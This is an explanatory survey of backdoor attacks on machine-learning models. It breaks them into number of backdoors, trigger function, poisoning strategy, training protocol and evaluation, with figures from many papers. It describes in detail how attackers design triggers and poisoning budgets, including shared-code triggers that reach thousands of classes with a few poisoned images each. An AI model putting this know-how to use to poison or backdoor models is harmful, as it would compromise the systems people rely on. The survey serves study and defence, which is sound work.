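# The components of a backdoor attack on a machine-learning model: number of backdoors, trigger function, poisoning strategy, training protocol and evaluation

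## What a backdoor attack is and which decisions make it up

A backdoor attack makes a machine-learning model produce an output chosen by the attacker when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model works as its owner expects on ordinary inputs. For example, a traffic-sign classifier might pass every test its owner runs and still classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign if someone sticks a yellow square on it. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) describes the backdoor as a second task that the model learns alongside its main one, usually because the attacker has secretly added examples of that task to the training data. The name comes from conventional software, where a backdoor is malicious code that gives access to anyone who knows, for example, a secret password.

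Building a backdoor attack takes five decisions: how many backdoors to implant (each ties one trigger to one output), what function inserts the trigger into an input, which training examples to poison and how to label them, how to train the model, and how to measure success. Few attackers can make all five, because someone else often controls the training.

### Adversarial examples and other kinds of poisoning

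An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. The attacker does not change the model. In its taxonomy, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes adversarial examples from backdoors by what the attacker must control. For an adversarial example, the attacker must control the inputs at test time. To use a backdoor planted through poisoned data, the attacker must also control some of the training data, and NIST knows of no other class of attack in the literature that needs both.

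Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that a backdoor is in most respects not worth the extra work of tampering with training, because an attacker who can alter inputs at test time may get the same misclassification without it. The advantage of a backdoor is that its trigger can be small, in some attacks a single pixel, whereas a universal adversarial perturbation (one alteration that works on many different inputs) has to change about 2 to 10% of the input. They call backdoors with triggers that large pointless. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) had argued in *BadNets* that backdoors would remain a threat even after a cure for adversarial examples, since recognising some property of an input and treating it specially is what neural networks are for. That argument is about what a defender could repair, and it holds however much work the attack takes.

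Some poisoning attacks corrupt the training data so that the model performs badly overall. Most poisoning research before 2017 studied attacks of this kind, often assuming that the attacker could supply a large part of the data, such as 20%. The model's owner notices the damage as soon as she tests it. A backdoored model passes the same test because the images in an ordinary validation set don't contain the trigger. Targeted poisoning aims at a few particular inputs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov distinguish it from a backdoor attack by whether the model has to generalise, since a targeted attack only needs the model to memorise, while a backdoor has to work on inputs that were never in the poisoned data.

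Some papers use the term "backdoor" more broadly. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) presents what it calls a triggerless backdoor attack, which alters no training data and no weights. It falls outside the definition above because the attacker plants nothing. So do the "natural" backdoors that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov class with test-time attacks. For example, adding a tennis ball or a pair of antlers to a picture can push a classifier trained without tampering towards a wrong label.

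### The two papers of 2017

Gu and colleagues considered users who cannot afford to train a large network and so outsource the training to a cloud provider. They first imagined adding a second network that detects the trigger, alongside the normal one, and a final layer that switches to the attacker's output when the second network detects the trigger. A provider cannot deliver this combined network because the user has fixed the architecture. But the provider can look for weights that make the user's own network behave like the combined one, and training on poisoned data produces such weights.

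Their first test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They picked training images at random, added copies with a bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and gave the copies a false label. They tried all 90 combinations of true and false digits. The trained networks gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of triggered images, and their error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the poisoned copies. In a test on US traffic signs, networks trained with a sticker as the trigger classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers then photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

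*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes a much weaker attacker, an insider who knows neither the model nor the training set and can only add a few images to a face-recognition system's training data. The trigger was a pair of glasses, meant to make the system identify any wearer as one chosen employee. With medium-sized purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images brought the success rate above 90%; the abstract rounds this number of images to "around 50". The training set held about 600,000 images, so less than 0.01% of it was poisoned. When the backdoor only had to work for slight variations of one photograph, five poisoned images were enough. Gu and colleagues had tested poisoning as little as 10% of their MNIST data and found that the attack still worked. The face-recognition result therefore extended the threat from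 dishonest training providers to anyone able to add a few dozen files to the training data.

### Notation and a running example

The clean training set D is a list of N pairs (x, y), each an input and its correct label. Training finds the weights θ of the model f. The trigger function T turns a clean input x into a triggered input T(x). The label map η gives the label the attacker wants for a triggered input whose true label is y. The attacker poisons a subset P of D. The size of P is the poison count, and its size divided by N is the poisoning rate. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) uses the same parts in its definition, with different letters.

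Training looks for weights that make the loss small, the loss ℓ on one example being a number that grows as the model's output departs from the label. When poisoned samples replace their originals, the total splits into a clean term and a backdoor term:

L(θ) = (1/N) · [ Σ ℓ(f(x), y) over the samples outside P + Σ ℓ(f(T(x)), η(y)) over the samples in P ]

Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the sum in much this way, and they stress that a trainer who doesn't know about the poison minimises the same loss she would have used on clean data. Every sample counts equally in that loss, so the poisoning rate alone sets the weight of the backdoor term. An attacker who controls the training can instead multiply that term by a factor λ of his choosing, as in the formulation for language models in *Shared Latent Structures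 Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026). Some published formulas blur this distinction. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios*, average the two terms separately, although in their scenario the victim does the training. Read literally, their formula would give a handful of poisoned samples the same total weight as the whole clean set, which ordinary training on the mixed data does not do.

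Two measurements describe the result of a backdoor attack. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs for which the model outputs the attacker's target. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test inputs that the model classifies correctly.

The running example is CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, divided equally among ten classes that include aeroplanes, cats and ships. The trigger is a white square, three pixels wide, in one corner, and T overwrites the pixels there. The square covers 9 of 1,024 pixels, which is under 1% and well below the size at which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov would have the attacker use an adversarial patch instead. The only target class is aeroplane, so η returns "aeroplane" whatever the true label. An attacker who poisons 500 training images has a poisoning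 rate of 1%. Clean accuracy uses all 10,000 test images. The ASR uses the 9,000 that show something other than an aeroplane, with the square added to each, because classifying an aeroplane as an aeroplane is not evidence that the trigger works.

*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition (2024)*, a survey of defences, defines the poisoning rate as the number of poisoned samples divided by the number of clean ones, whereas Guo and colleagues divide by the size of the whole mixed set. If 500 images in a mixed set of 50,000 are poisoned, the rate is 1.01% by the first definition and 1% by the second. The difference matters only at high rates.

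### What the attacker can reach

An attacker may be able to change the training data, the training process or the finished model. In every case, the attacker also needs a way to put the trigger in the model's input after deployment.

An attacker who can access only the data chooses the number of backdoors, the trigger function and the samples to poison. If the victim labels the data herself, the attacker has to work with correct labels, which NIST lists as a separate limit on the attacker's capability. The attacker can't control the training protocol or directly measure success before the victim deploys the model, but can rehearse on a substitute model. *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this with an 18-layer network in place of the victim's 34-layer one. Poisoning also takes effort. Where a platform collects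 data from many users, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov take this effort to be roughly proportional to the number of compromised samples, since the attacker has to open accounts and get past moderators.

An attacker who controls the training process can make all five decisions. In *BadNets*, the attacker is the training provider, who may add samples, change the learning rate or batch size, and even set weights by hand. But the user specifies the architecture and rejects any model whose accuracy on her private validation set is below the level she asked for. The attacker therefore has to keep accuracy on clean inputs high without seeing that set.

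An attacker with access to the finished model alters its weights and passes it on. The attacker still chooses how many backdoors to insert and which triggers and targets they use. Editing the weights directly replaces the training protocol and may require no poisoned samples, and the attacker can measure the ASR on the same model that the victim will receive. Guo and colleagues set this case aside as less common, whereas *Shared Latent Structures* tests edited weights alongside poisoning and fine-tuning. In practice, this case overlaps with control over training, because someone who downloads a public model can also train it further on poisoned data before uploading it again. Li and colleagues use a finer list of six entry points: code, outsourced training, pretrained models, poisoned data, collaborative learning and tampering after deployment. The coarser division is enough here to show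 who makes which decision.

### Other ways of dividing the process

Researchers have divided backdoor attacks into different steps, mostly according to the part they wanted to improve. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2023) proposes a new way of picking the images to poison and uses only two components, poison sampling and trigger injection. Li and colleagues describe three steps: generating the poisoned set, injecting the backdoor and activating it. Zhu and colleagues list five steps and mark who carries out each. The adversary designs the trigger, selects samples and generates the poisoned versions, the user trains the model, and the adversary then activates the backdoor.

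| Decision | He and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of backdoors | no separate component | no separate step | no separate step; the label rule is part of generating poisoned samples |
| Trigger function | trigger injection | poisoning set generation | trigger design and sample generation |
| Poisoning strategy | poison sampling; labels under trigger injection | poisoning set generation | sample selection; labels under sample generation |
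| Training protocol | left to the victim | backdoor injection | training by the user |
| Evaluation | defined after the pipeline | no separate step; activation comes last | no separate step; activation comes last |

The vocabulary can mislead because papers use the same word for different steps. He and colleagues use "injection" to mean stamping the trigger on an image, while Li and colleagues use it to mean training the network. Activation is something the attacker does to a deployed model, while evaluation is a measurement a researcher makes under stated conditions. An attacker can activate a backdoor that nobody has properly evaluated. *BadDet* (2022), on attacks against object detectors, ends its account of the attack before activation, with a model trained on a poisoned dataset. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, sorts its analysis into data, model architecture,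 algorithm and learning procedure. The five-part account includes architecture in the training protocol.

None of these schemes includes the number of backdoors as a separate decision. That doesn't matter in the usual experiment, which has one trigger and one target. With more than one backdoor, the attacker has to choose the number first, because it determines how many trigger functions are needed, what the label map looks like, how many poisoned samples each backdoor gets from a fixed supply, and how many success rates there are to report.

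Results from Zhu and colleagues on CIFAR-10 show that an attack's success rate (ASR) can depend heavily on its target labels. They used a patch as the trigger and poisoned randomly chosen samples. When every triggered image was to receive the same label, poisoning 108 images, or 0.216% of the training set, gave an ASR of about 63%. When each class was to be classified as the next one, so that the same patch had ten different targets, the same poisoning rate gave an ASR of less than 1%. With 432 poisoned images, the ASR was 89% with one target and 76% with ten. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of backdoors, since in the ten-target version the network must also recognise what the picture shows before it can give the attacker's answer. But the two attacks would look identical in a description that covered only the trigger, the poisoning rate and the training.

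## Counting backdoors: triggers, targets and the map between them

Zhu and colleagues' ten-target attack used a single patch, so it could count as one backdoor or as ten. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) treats a single trigger with many targets as one backdoor. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (Hou, Hua and colleagues, 2022) counts one backdoor for each target class, even when several different triggers can activate it. Researchers also disagree about what a single trigger is. In the One-to-N attack, the brightness of a small square determines which target the model outputs. *One-to-N Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Spherical Trigger* (Shan, Lian and Wang, 2025) describes this as one trigger design with adjustable settings, whereas Wang, Tian and colleagues describe it as several distinct triggers.

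The most useful unit for counting backdoors is the trigger-target pair, because each pair needs its own poisoned samples and can succeed or fail separately. When there are several triggers, the label map η(y, t) gives the label the attacker wants for an image of class y that carries trigger t. The number of backdoors is the number of different pairs (t, η(y, t)), leaving out the classes on which the attacker wants the trigger to do nothing.

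### Eight configurations on ten classes

The table applies the common configurations to the running example, with the CIFAR-10 classes numbered from 0 (aeroplane) to 9 (truck). The last column gives the number of different wrong labels the attacker can obtain from one photograph of a ship.

| Configuration | Label map in the example | Triggers | Targets | Pairs | Wrong labels for one ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
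| All-to-one | η(y) = aeroplane | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Source-specific | η(ship) = aeroplane; other classes keep their label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All-to-all | η(y) = (y + 1) mod 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| One-to-N, with three shades of square | white gives aeroplane, grey gives cat, black gives truck | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| N-to-One, with squares in three corners | all three squares together give aeroplane; fewer change nothing | 1, in three parts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
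| Several triggers, one target | a square in any one of three corners gives aeroplane | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| M-to-N, with M = 3 and N = 4 | three triggers each for aeroplane, cat, dog and truck | 12 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Any class chosen at test time | η(y, t) = c for the trigger t that belongs to class c | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

### One trigger with one or many targets

In an all-to-one attack, the network only has to detect the square. A source-specific attack also has one pair, but the network has to recognise both the square and the ship, and disregard the square on everything else. The attacker teaches this exception through the choice of poisoned samples. The names are easy to confuse. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) uses "One2One" for an attack with one source class and one target. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Ni and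 colleagues, 2022) uses "One-to-One" for an attack with one trigger and one target, which includes the ordinary all-to-one attack.

In an all-to-all attack, adding a square makes the network classify aeroplanes as automobiles, ships as trucks and trucks as aeroplanes. Since the network must also recognise the picture, the backdoor task is at least as hard as the ordinary one. Wang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a white three-pixel square like the one in the running example. The loss on poisoned samples fell rapidly in the first epochs with one target, but stayed above the loss on clean samples with ten. When they poisoned 0.2% of the training set, the ASR was 87.8% with one target, 50.7% with five and 43.8% with ten.

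The five-target attack is an example of what Wang and colleagues call All-to-X, in which the attacker divides the classes into X groups and gives each group its own target. The ASR depends on the grouping as well as on X. They trained networks on 200 random two-target maps and found that the attack tended to work better when similar classes shared a target (correlation 0.51). Their explanation is that the network can draw a simpler boundary around cats and dogs than around dogs and trucks. They also expected a target to be easier to learn if it looked unlike the classes sent to it, but they report that this correlation (0.42) was not statistically significant.

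Their own method uses both ideas. It groups the classes that a substitute network represents similarly, then gives each group a distant target. One of the resulting two-target maps assigns cats, dogs and frogs to the truck class, and everything else to the dog class. With five targets and 0.2% of the data poisoned, the method raised the ASR from 50.7% to 73.0%. Both attacks had the same number of triggers, targets and pairs, so these counts alone are not enough to predict how well an attack will work.

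The pair is an awkward unit for all-to-all attacks because it gives ten backdoors for an attack defined by one short formula. A reason to count ten is that the network has to learn each association from examples, since the class numbers are arbitrary and nothing in a photograph of an aeroplane indicates that automobile comes next. However, all ten depend on recognising the same square, so a defender who makes the network ignore it disables them all at once.

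The number of pairs also doesn't show how much choice the attacker has. In the running example, an all-to-all attack and an attack with a separate trigger for each class both have ten pairs. The all-to-all attack can only make the model classify a ship with a square on it as a truck, while the other attack can make the model classify the same ship as any of the nine other classes, depending on the trigger. A description of an attack therefore needs the label map as well as the number of pairs.

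### Different triggers for different targets

Hou and colleagues give an example of why an attacker might want this choice. A thief wants to enter several managers' offices at a company that controls the doors with face recognition. The thief needs to be identified as each manager in turn, but a model with an all-to-all backdoor would always identify the thief's face as the same manager.

Mingfu Xue and others introduced the One-to-N attack in 2020. As Hou and colleagues describe it, the attacker changes the pixels in a small square in the bottom right corner of the image, and each level of change has its own target. The network must distinguish the levels, but it doesn't have to use the rest of the image. Hou and colleagues report that One-to-N has lower success rates than their own attack, particularly after common image-processing steps. They were evaluating a rival method, but the weakness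 is plausible because anything that alters the brightness of the square could change one trigger into another.

A comparison by Wang and colleagues supports counting One-to-N as N separate backdoors. They trained One-to-N and All-to-X attacks with 2, 5, 8 and 10 targets, poisoning 5% of CIFAR-10 each time, and applied a defence that looks for signs of overfitting to a trigger. The defence brought the ASR of One-to-N below 40% in all four cases. It did so for All-to-X only with two targets, and with ten targets the ASR remained at 72.5%. The One-to-N network kept the weakness of an ordinary all-to-one attack, as expected if it had learned several all-to-one backdoors side by side.

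Two settings of a trigger count as two triggers only if the network can distinguish them. Shan and colleagues tested this with point clouds, which represent a three-dimensional object as a set of points. Their trigger was a small sphere of added points, and its position selected the target. They trained a network with the sphere in one position and then moved the sphere. The ASR was close to 100% at the original position and generally fell as the sphere moved away, dropping to about 5% at a distance of 0.26 in a box of width 1. Spheres much closer together than that would start to set off each other's targets, so the available space limits how many backdoors the design allows.

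The main experiments stayed well within this limit, using at most four targets, with the single spheres at least 1.0 apart. On a collection of 40 kinds of object, about 98 poisoned samples out of 9,843, shared among four targets, gave an average ASR of 94.4%. Using a pair of spheres as each trigger raised the average to 99.4%. These results show that a network can learn four well-separated settings from about 25 examples each, but the experiments didn't test crowded settings.

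Other designs separate the triggers differently. Xue and colleagues hid a pattern in the red, green or blue channel of an image and gave each colour a different target. They call this N-to-N, although it has three triggers, three targets and three trigger-target pairs, as does a One-to-N attack with three shades. On CIFAR-10, the average ASR was between 93% and 95% for each colour, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.26 percentage points. *SFIBA* (2025) gives each class its own region of the image. *Multi-target & Multi-trigger Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, a 2023 poster, varies the value of the trigger to extend One-to-N to networks that process graphs. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) lets the attacker choose any target class at test time, so its trigger function takes that class as a second input.

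An attacker can also give one target several triggers, any one of which is enough. The network then has to learn each pattern but can treat them alike once it has recognised them. The M-to-N attack gives each of N targets M triggers. Hou and colleagues present the extra triggers as backups, because a defender has to destroy all M of them to protect a target.

A network may not learn every trigger an attacker plants. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024), a study of ten existing triggers, found that different triggers can coexist in one dataset, but that some overwrite others, even at poisoning rates of 0.2% or 0.5%. When the attacker plants triggers one after another, one trigger may also activate a backdoor trained with another (cross-activation). The network may therefore learn fewer separate rules than the number of trigger-target pairs the attacker planned, because overwriting removes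 a backdoor, and a trigger that works only by cross-activation can have a high ASR without adding one.

### Triggers that must all be present

N-to-One requires all N triggers to appear in the same input. If each of three corners of a CIFAR-10 image can hold a square, there are eight possible combinations, including no squares. The network should output "aeroplane" when all three squares are present and the correct label for the other seven combinations. Since no square is supposed to work alone, the three squares together make up one trigger, and the attack has one trigger-target pair.

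Xue and colleagues built such an attack from their colour-channel patterns. The average ASR on CIFAR-10 was 90.22% when all three channels carried a pattern and about 25% when only one did. They conclude that a single pattern does not activate the backdoor, but it still sends about a quarter of images to the attacker's target, which is a substantial effect.

Their training data make the result harder to interpret. Each poisoned image had a pattern in only one channel and carried the target label, so the network had no examples from which to learn to ignore a single pattern. Their N-to-N attack also paired images containing one pattern with a target label, and there a single pattern succeeded more than 90% of the time. The difference may come from the poisoning rate, which was 10% for N-to-N but ranged from 1% to 5% for N-to-One. At the lower rates, the network may have learned each pattern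 so weakly that only all three together changed the label. If that is right, adding more poisoned samples could let each pattern work alone and turn the attack into one with three triggers and three pairs.

Vu, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *A4O*, directly train the network to require a combination of alterations. They apply a slight warp, faint noise and a sharpening filter in turn to the same image. Each is weaker than it would be in an attack that used it alone, which makes the combination hard to see. In their main setting, 10% of the training images receive all three alterations and the target label. For each alteration, another 5% or so receive only that one and keep their true label. Vu and colleagues added these correctly labelled images because a network might otherwise rely on one alteration and ignore the rest. In total, the attack alters about a quarter of the training set.

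The full combination had an ASR of 99.96% on CIFAR-10 and almost 100% on two other datasets. A single component succeeded in about 20 to 40% of cases, even though the training data had paired it with correct labels. If the measurement included images that already belonged to the target class, which makes up 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set, they may account for some of these successes.

Vu and colleagues also trained a separate backdoor with each weakened component. On CIFAR-10, the warp alone reached 90.72% and the sharpening filter 93.77%. The noise reached only 10.62%, about what a network that ignored it would score if the test included the target class, so it did little as a trigger on its own. These single-component tests cannot show whether the combined attack needs all three components or only two. Vu and colleagues describe A4O as an extended kind of single-trigger attack, which agrees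 with counting it as one pair.

### One function with a different pattern for every input

Sample-specific triggers are the hardest to count. The attacker uses a function g to compute a pattern from each image, so even two images of ships receive different patterns. The definition in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also requires each pattern to work only on the image it came from. For two different images x and x′, adding g(x) to x produces the attacker's target, while adding g(x′) to x leaves the correct label unchanged.

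One can argue for counting many backdoors in the running example. If a trigger is a pattern of pixels, the 9,000 images used to measure the ASR carry up to 9,000 triggers, and the attacker could produce any number more. The patterns are also separate for a defender, who cannot use the pattern recovered from one image to find or block the pattern on the next. Ma and colleagues point out that defences which reconstruct a single universal trigger fail for this reason.

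The argument for counting one backdoor is that the network learns a single condition with a single target. The attack works on images the network has never seen, so it must have learned a relation between a pattern and the picture underneath, roughly that the pattern fits the picture, rather than memorised thousands of patterns. The attacker also designs only one function, and one success rate describes the result.

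Counting a sample-specific trigger as one backdoor is more consistent with how the other configurations are counted. The ship determines the pattern, so the attacker can't choose a different one. A One-to-N attack can also use a single function, with the brightness of the square as a setting, but there the attacker can choose among several patterns for the same ship and get a different label from each. With a sample-specific trigger, the pair is then the function g and its target.

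This count depends on Ma and colleagues' condition. If the patterns made for other images also worked on the ship, the attacker would have many triggers that lead from one picture to the same target. The attack would then be closer to the configuration with several triggers and one target, even though a single function produced all the patterns.

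## What the number of backdoors demands of the other stages

An attacker who plants K backdoors needs K × m poisoned samples if each backdoor needs m and planting one doesn't make another easier to plant. The running example uses 500 images, or 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, for one backdoor. Ten backdoors, each with its own trigger and target, would use 5,000 images, or 10%. An attacker who can alter only 500 images would have 50 for each of the ten backdoors.

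The total number of poisoned images becomes unrealistic when there are many classes. ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs, has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. *IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 120 poisoned images per class. A backdoor for every class would then need 120,000 poisoned images, more than 9% of the collection.

This calculation can be wrong in either direction, because m depends on the triggers and because backdoors can help or hinder each other. Two experiments used the budget of the running example, 5,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images for ten triggers, and got different results. In *Marksman Backdoor*, a baseline attack with a different patch for each class had an average ASR of 48.7%. Poisoning half the training set raised this to 99.0% but lowered accuracy on clean images by 5.8 percentage points. *Shortcuts Everywhere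 and Nowhere* used ten triggers of different kinds, from a single altered pixel to a slight warp of the whole picture, and reached an ASR of 86.4% with randomly chosen targets.

### Triggers that share their parts

Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) found in *Universal Backdoor Attacks* that an attacker can backdoor every class with far fewer poisoned samples if similar classes have similar triggers. Their attacker can alter images and labels in a dataset scraped from the web. The attacker doesn't know the victim's network, but can use a public image classifier as a surrogate for it.

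The attacker first passes 25 images of each class through the surrogate and records their features, which are the numbers in the network's next-to-last layer. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, compresses the features to 30 numbers that separate the classes as well as possible. The attacker averages each number over the images of a class, which gives μᵢ(y) for class y and position i, and then averages over all the classes, which gives cᵢ. The class then receives a code of 30 bits:

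bᵢ(y) = 1 if μᵢ(y) > cᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

To make a poisoned sample for class y, the attacker draws the code as 30 black or white squares in the top left corner of a randomly chosen image and labels the image y. The squares cover 3.8% of the image. After training, adding the same squares to any other image should make the network predict y.

Two breeds of dog tend to have similar features, so their codes match in most positions. Poisoned samples for one breed therefore help the network learn the trigger for the other. If the attacker spreads 2,000 poisoned images over 1,000 classes, only two carry the full code of each class, but all 2,000 carry a value for each of the 30 bits.

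As a baseline, Schneider and colleagues gave each class an independent trigger, a grid of randomly coloured squares of the same size in the same place. The table compares the two attacks, with the number of poisoned images per class calculated from the totals. The three larger datasets come from ImageNet-21K, a bigger collection of the same kind. The ASR is averaged over all target classes.

| Classes | Poisoned images | Per class | Share of training set | ASR, shared codes | ASR, independent triggers |
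|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 0.16% | 80.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 0.39% | 95.5% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 8 | 0.62% | 95.7% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 12,000 | 6 | 0.40% | 99.73% | 99.98% |
| 4,000 | 12,000 | 3 | 0.22% | 91.75% | 0.03% |
| 6,000 | 12,000 | 2 | 0.15% | 47.31% | 0.02% |

According to the abstract, the attack can control models with up to 6,000 classes at a poisoning rate of 0.15%. In that setting, shown in the last row of the table, the attack fails more often than it succeeds. The backdoored ImageNet-1K models were as accurate on clean images as a model trained without poison.

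The trigger's design also affects the budget. Schneider and colleagues tried a second version of the trigger, which divides the whole picture into 30 rectangles and tints each one faintly in one of two colours. With two poisoned images per class its ASR was only 0.4%, and it needed eight per class to reach 92.9%. The ASR of independent triggers of this kind never rose above 0.1%.

### Why independent triggers succeed all at once

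Raising the number of poisoned images per class from five to eight increased the ASR of the independent patches from 2.1% to 100%. This jump is due to the order in which a network learns. Schneider and colleagues trained for up to 90 epochs, or passes through the training data, and found that the network learned the independent triggers only after about 70, when it had begun to overfit, memorising individual training images and no longer improving on new ones.

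Many trainers stop a run at this point, a practice called early stopping. If there are too few poisoned images for each trigger, the run ends before the network has learned any of the backdoors. With a few more poisoned images per class, the network learns earlier, and nearly all the backdoors appear together. The network learns the shared codes gradually throughout training, so stopping early enough to prevent this would also reduce accuracy on clean images.

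These results weaken one of Schneider and colleagues' arguments for shared codes. Their argument is that an ordinary attack needs hundreds of poisoned samples per class, so attacking every class separately would take more than 10% of the data. But their independent patches needed only eight images per class on ImageNet-1K, or 0.62% of the data, and six per class on the 2,000-class dataset. On ImageNet-1K, shared codes reached 95.5% success with five images per class, so they saved less than half of the poisoned images that independent triggers needed for full success. Shared codes save more if the attacker will accept 80% success, and they are much less sensitive to when training stops.

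The baseline in *Marksman Backdoor* failed with several times more poisoned images per class than were enough on ImageNet-1K. It used an independent patch for each class of Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 100,000 training images. When the attacker poisoned 10% of the data, or about 50 images per class, the ASR was 0.3%. The two experiments differ in image size, patch design and training schedule, any of which could explain the different results. An attacker therefore can't take m from one experiment and multiply it by the number of classes in another.

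### Codes that collide

Thirty bits allow about 1.07 billion different codes. If the attacker assigned random codes to 1,000 classes, the chance that at least two would match would be about 0.05%. Codes computed from features are far less evenly spread. Two similar classes can fall on the same side of the average in all 30 positions. They then have the same trigger but different labels, and no training can make the network give both answers to it.

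Schneider and colleagues attribute the ceiling of about 96% on ImageNet-1K to this. With 5,000 poisoned images, the ASR was 100% for the median class and 0% for the worst, as expected if a trigger shared by two colliding classes works for only one of them.

Longer codes should separate more classes, although Schneider and colleagues expect them to need more poisoned samples. Lin and colleagues, who build on the same codes, tested three lengths on ImageNet-1K with 0.62% of the data poisoned. The ASR was 83.8% with 40 bits, 92.7% with 50 and 95.3% with 60. Other factors matter too, since the attack on 2,000 classes reached 99.73% with 30 bits. It used a different surrogate, CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP's features may have separated those classes better.

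### One poisoned image for a class

Schneider and colleagues tested whether poison for some classes helps the attack on others. They divided the 1,000 ImageNet classes into a group A of 900 and a group B of 100. They kept exactly one poisoned image in each class in B while adding more and more to the classes in A. The attack success rate for B rose from almost nothing to more than 70%. Independent triggers showed no such effect.

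The classes in A do not have to be numerous. With 4,600 poisoned images in total, the ASR for B was 72.8% when the remaining 4,500 were spread over 900 classes (five each) and 67.7% when they were concentrated in 100 classes (45 each). The attacker can therefore place most of the poison wherever it is easiest, such as in classes nobody considers sensitive, and still attack a class with a single poisoned image. Schneider and colleagues conclude that a trainer who wants to protect a few important classes has to check the whole dataset.

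The poisoning this attack needs is better described as a shared number of poisoned samples to teach the network the code, plus one or two per class to tie each label to its own combination of bits. The formula K × m is wrong here. The number of samples per class still limits the attack, as the result for 6,000 classes shows. Two images per class gave 80.1% with 1,000 classes but 47.3% with 6,000, even though the total number of poisoned images was six times larger.

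### Triggers that are hard to see

The black and white squares are easy to notice. Lin and colleagues keep the triggers related but replace the squares with a faint pattern over the whole image. They treat each class as a point in a graph and link two classes if their codes differ in fewer than five bits, with stronger links for closer codes. A graph convolutional network, which computes an output for each point partly from its neighbours, then produces one pattern per class. Its training rewards patterns that make a public classifier choose the target class and penalises those that alter the image too much.

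With two poisoned images per class on ImageNet-1K, IU had an ASR of 72.0%. Lin and colleagues compare this with 0.4% for the earlier attack, but that figure is for its tinted version. The version with squares reached 80.1% with the same amount of poison. IU's advantage is therefore its less visible triggers, and it is somewhat less successful at low poisoning rates. The paper's abstract reports an ASR of up to 91.3% at poisoning rates as low as 0.16%, but its tables list 91.3% at a rate of 0.62%.

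The links between classes have a large effect on the ASR. At a poisoning rate of 0.62% and the standard limit on visibility, the ASR was 15.1% without links, 91.3% with the chosen rule and 77.6% when the rule linked classes that differed in up to nine bits. According to Lin and colleagues, too many links make the patterns interfere with each other. Related triggers have to be similar enough for the network to learn them together but still different enough to tell apart.

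The attack also needs many classes. With eight poisoned images per class, Lin and colleagues report an ASR of 93.8% on ImageNet-1K but only 23.3% on CIFAR-10, where those images make up 0.16% of the data. They argue that ten classes are too few for the triggers to reinforce one another. An attacker in the running example would therefore gain a lot from this method if they wanted a thousand backdoors, but little if they wanted ten.

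Lin and colleagues also offer a formula for how the number of classes raises the demands on a trigger. For each wrong class k, they measure how far the trigger moves the network's scores in favour of the target rather than k. They divide the average of these gaps by their standard deviation and call the result the Trigger Separability Index, or TSI. Under their assumptions, with K classes,

ASR ≥ 1 − (K − 1) · exp(−TSI² / 2),

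and the trigger should on average beat even its closest rival once the TSI exceeds √(2 ln(K − 1)). This threshold is about 2.1 for ten classes, 3.7 for 1,000 and 4.2 for 6,000. It grows slowly, because each extra class adds only one more rival.

Lin and colleagues measured an ASR of 91.3% at the setting where the TSI was 6.19, but the formula guarantees more than 99.99% for a single class with that TSI. One reason may be that some classes fall well below the average. The derivation also ignores how strongly the network favours the true class before the attacker adds the trigger, so a positive gap is not enough to change the network's answer.

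### Letting a network generate the triggers

Marksman's trigger function is T(c, x) = x + g(c, x), where g is a neural network that produces a faint pattern for image x and target class c. The attacker therefore doesn't have to design or store a pattern for each class. The attacker trains g and the classifier together, so that g learns to produce patterns that the classifier learns to respond to.

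On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned, *Marksman Backdoor* reports an average ASR of 100% when every test image is targeted at each of the nine wrong classes. On the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, the ASR was 99.9%, compared with 0.3% for independent patches. Accuracy on clean images fell by no more than one percentage point on any of the four datasets. With this method, extra targets therefore place most of their demands on the training protocol, which the attacker must control, rather than on the poisoned data.

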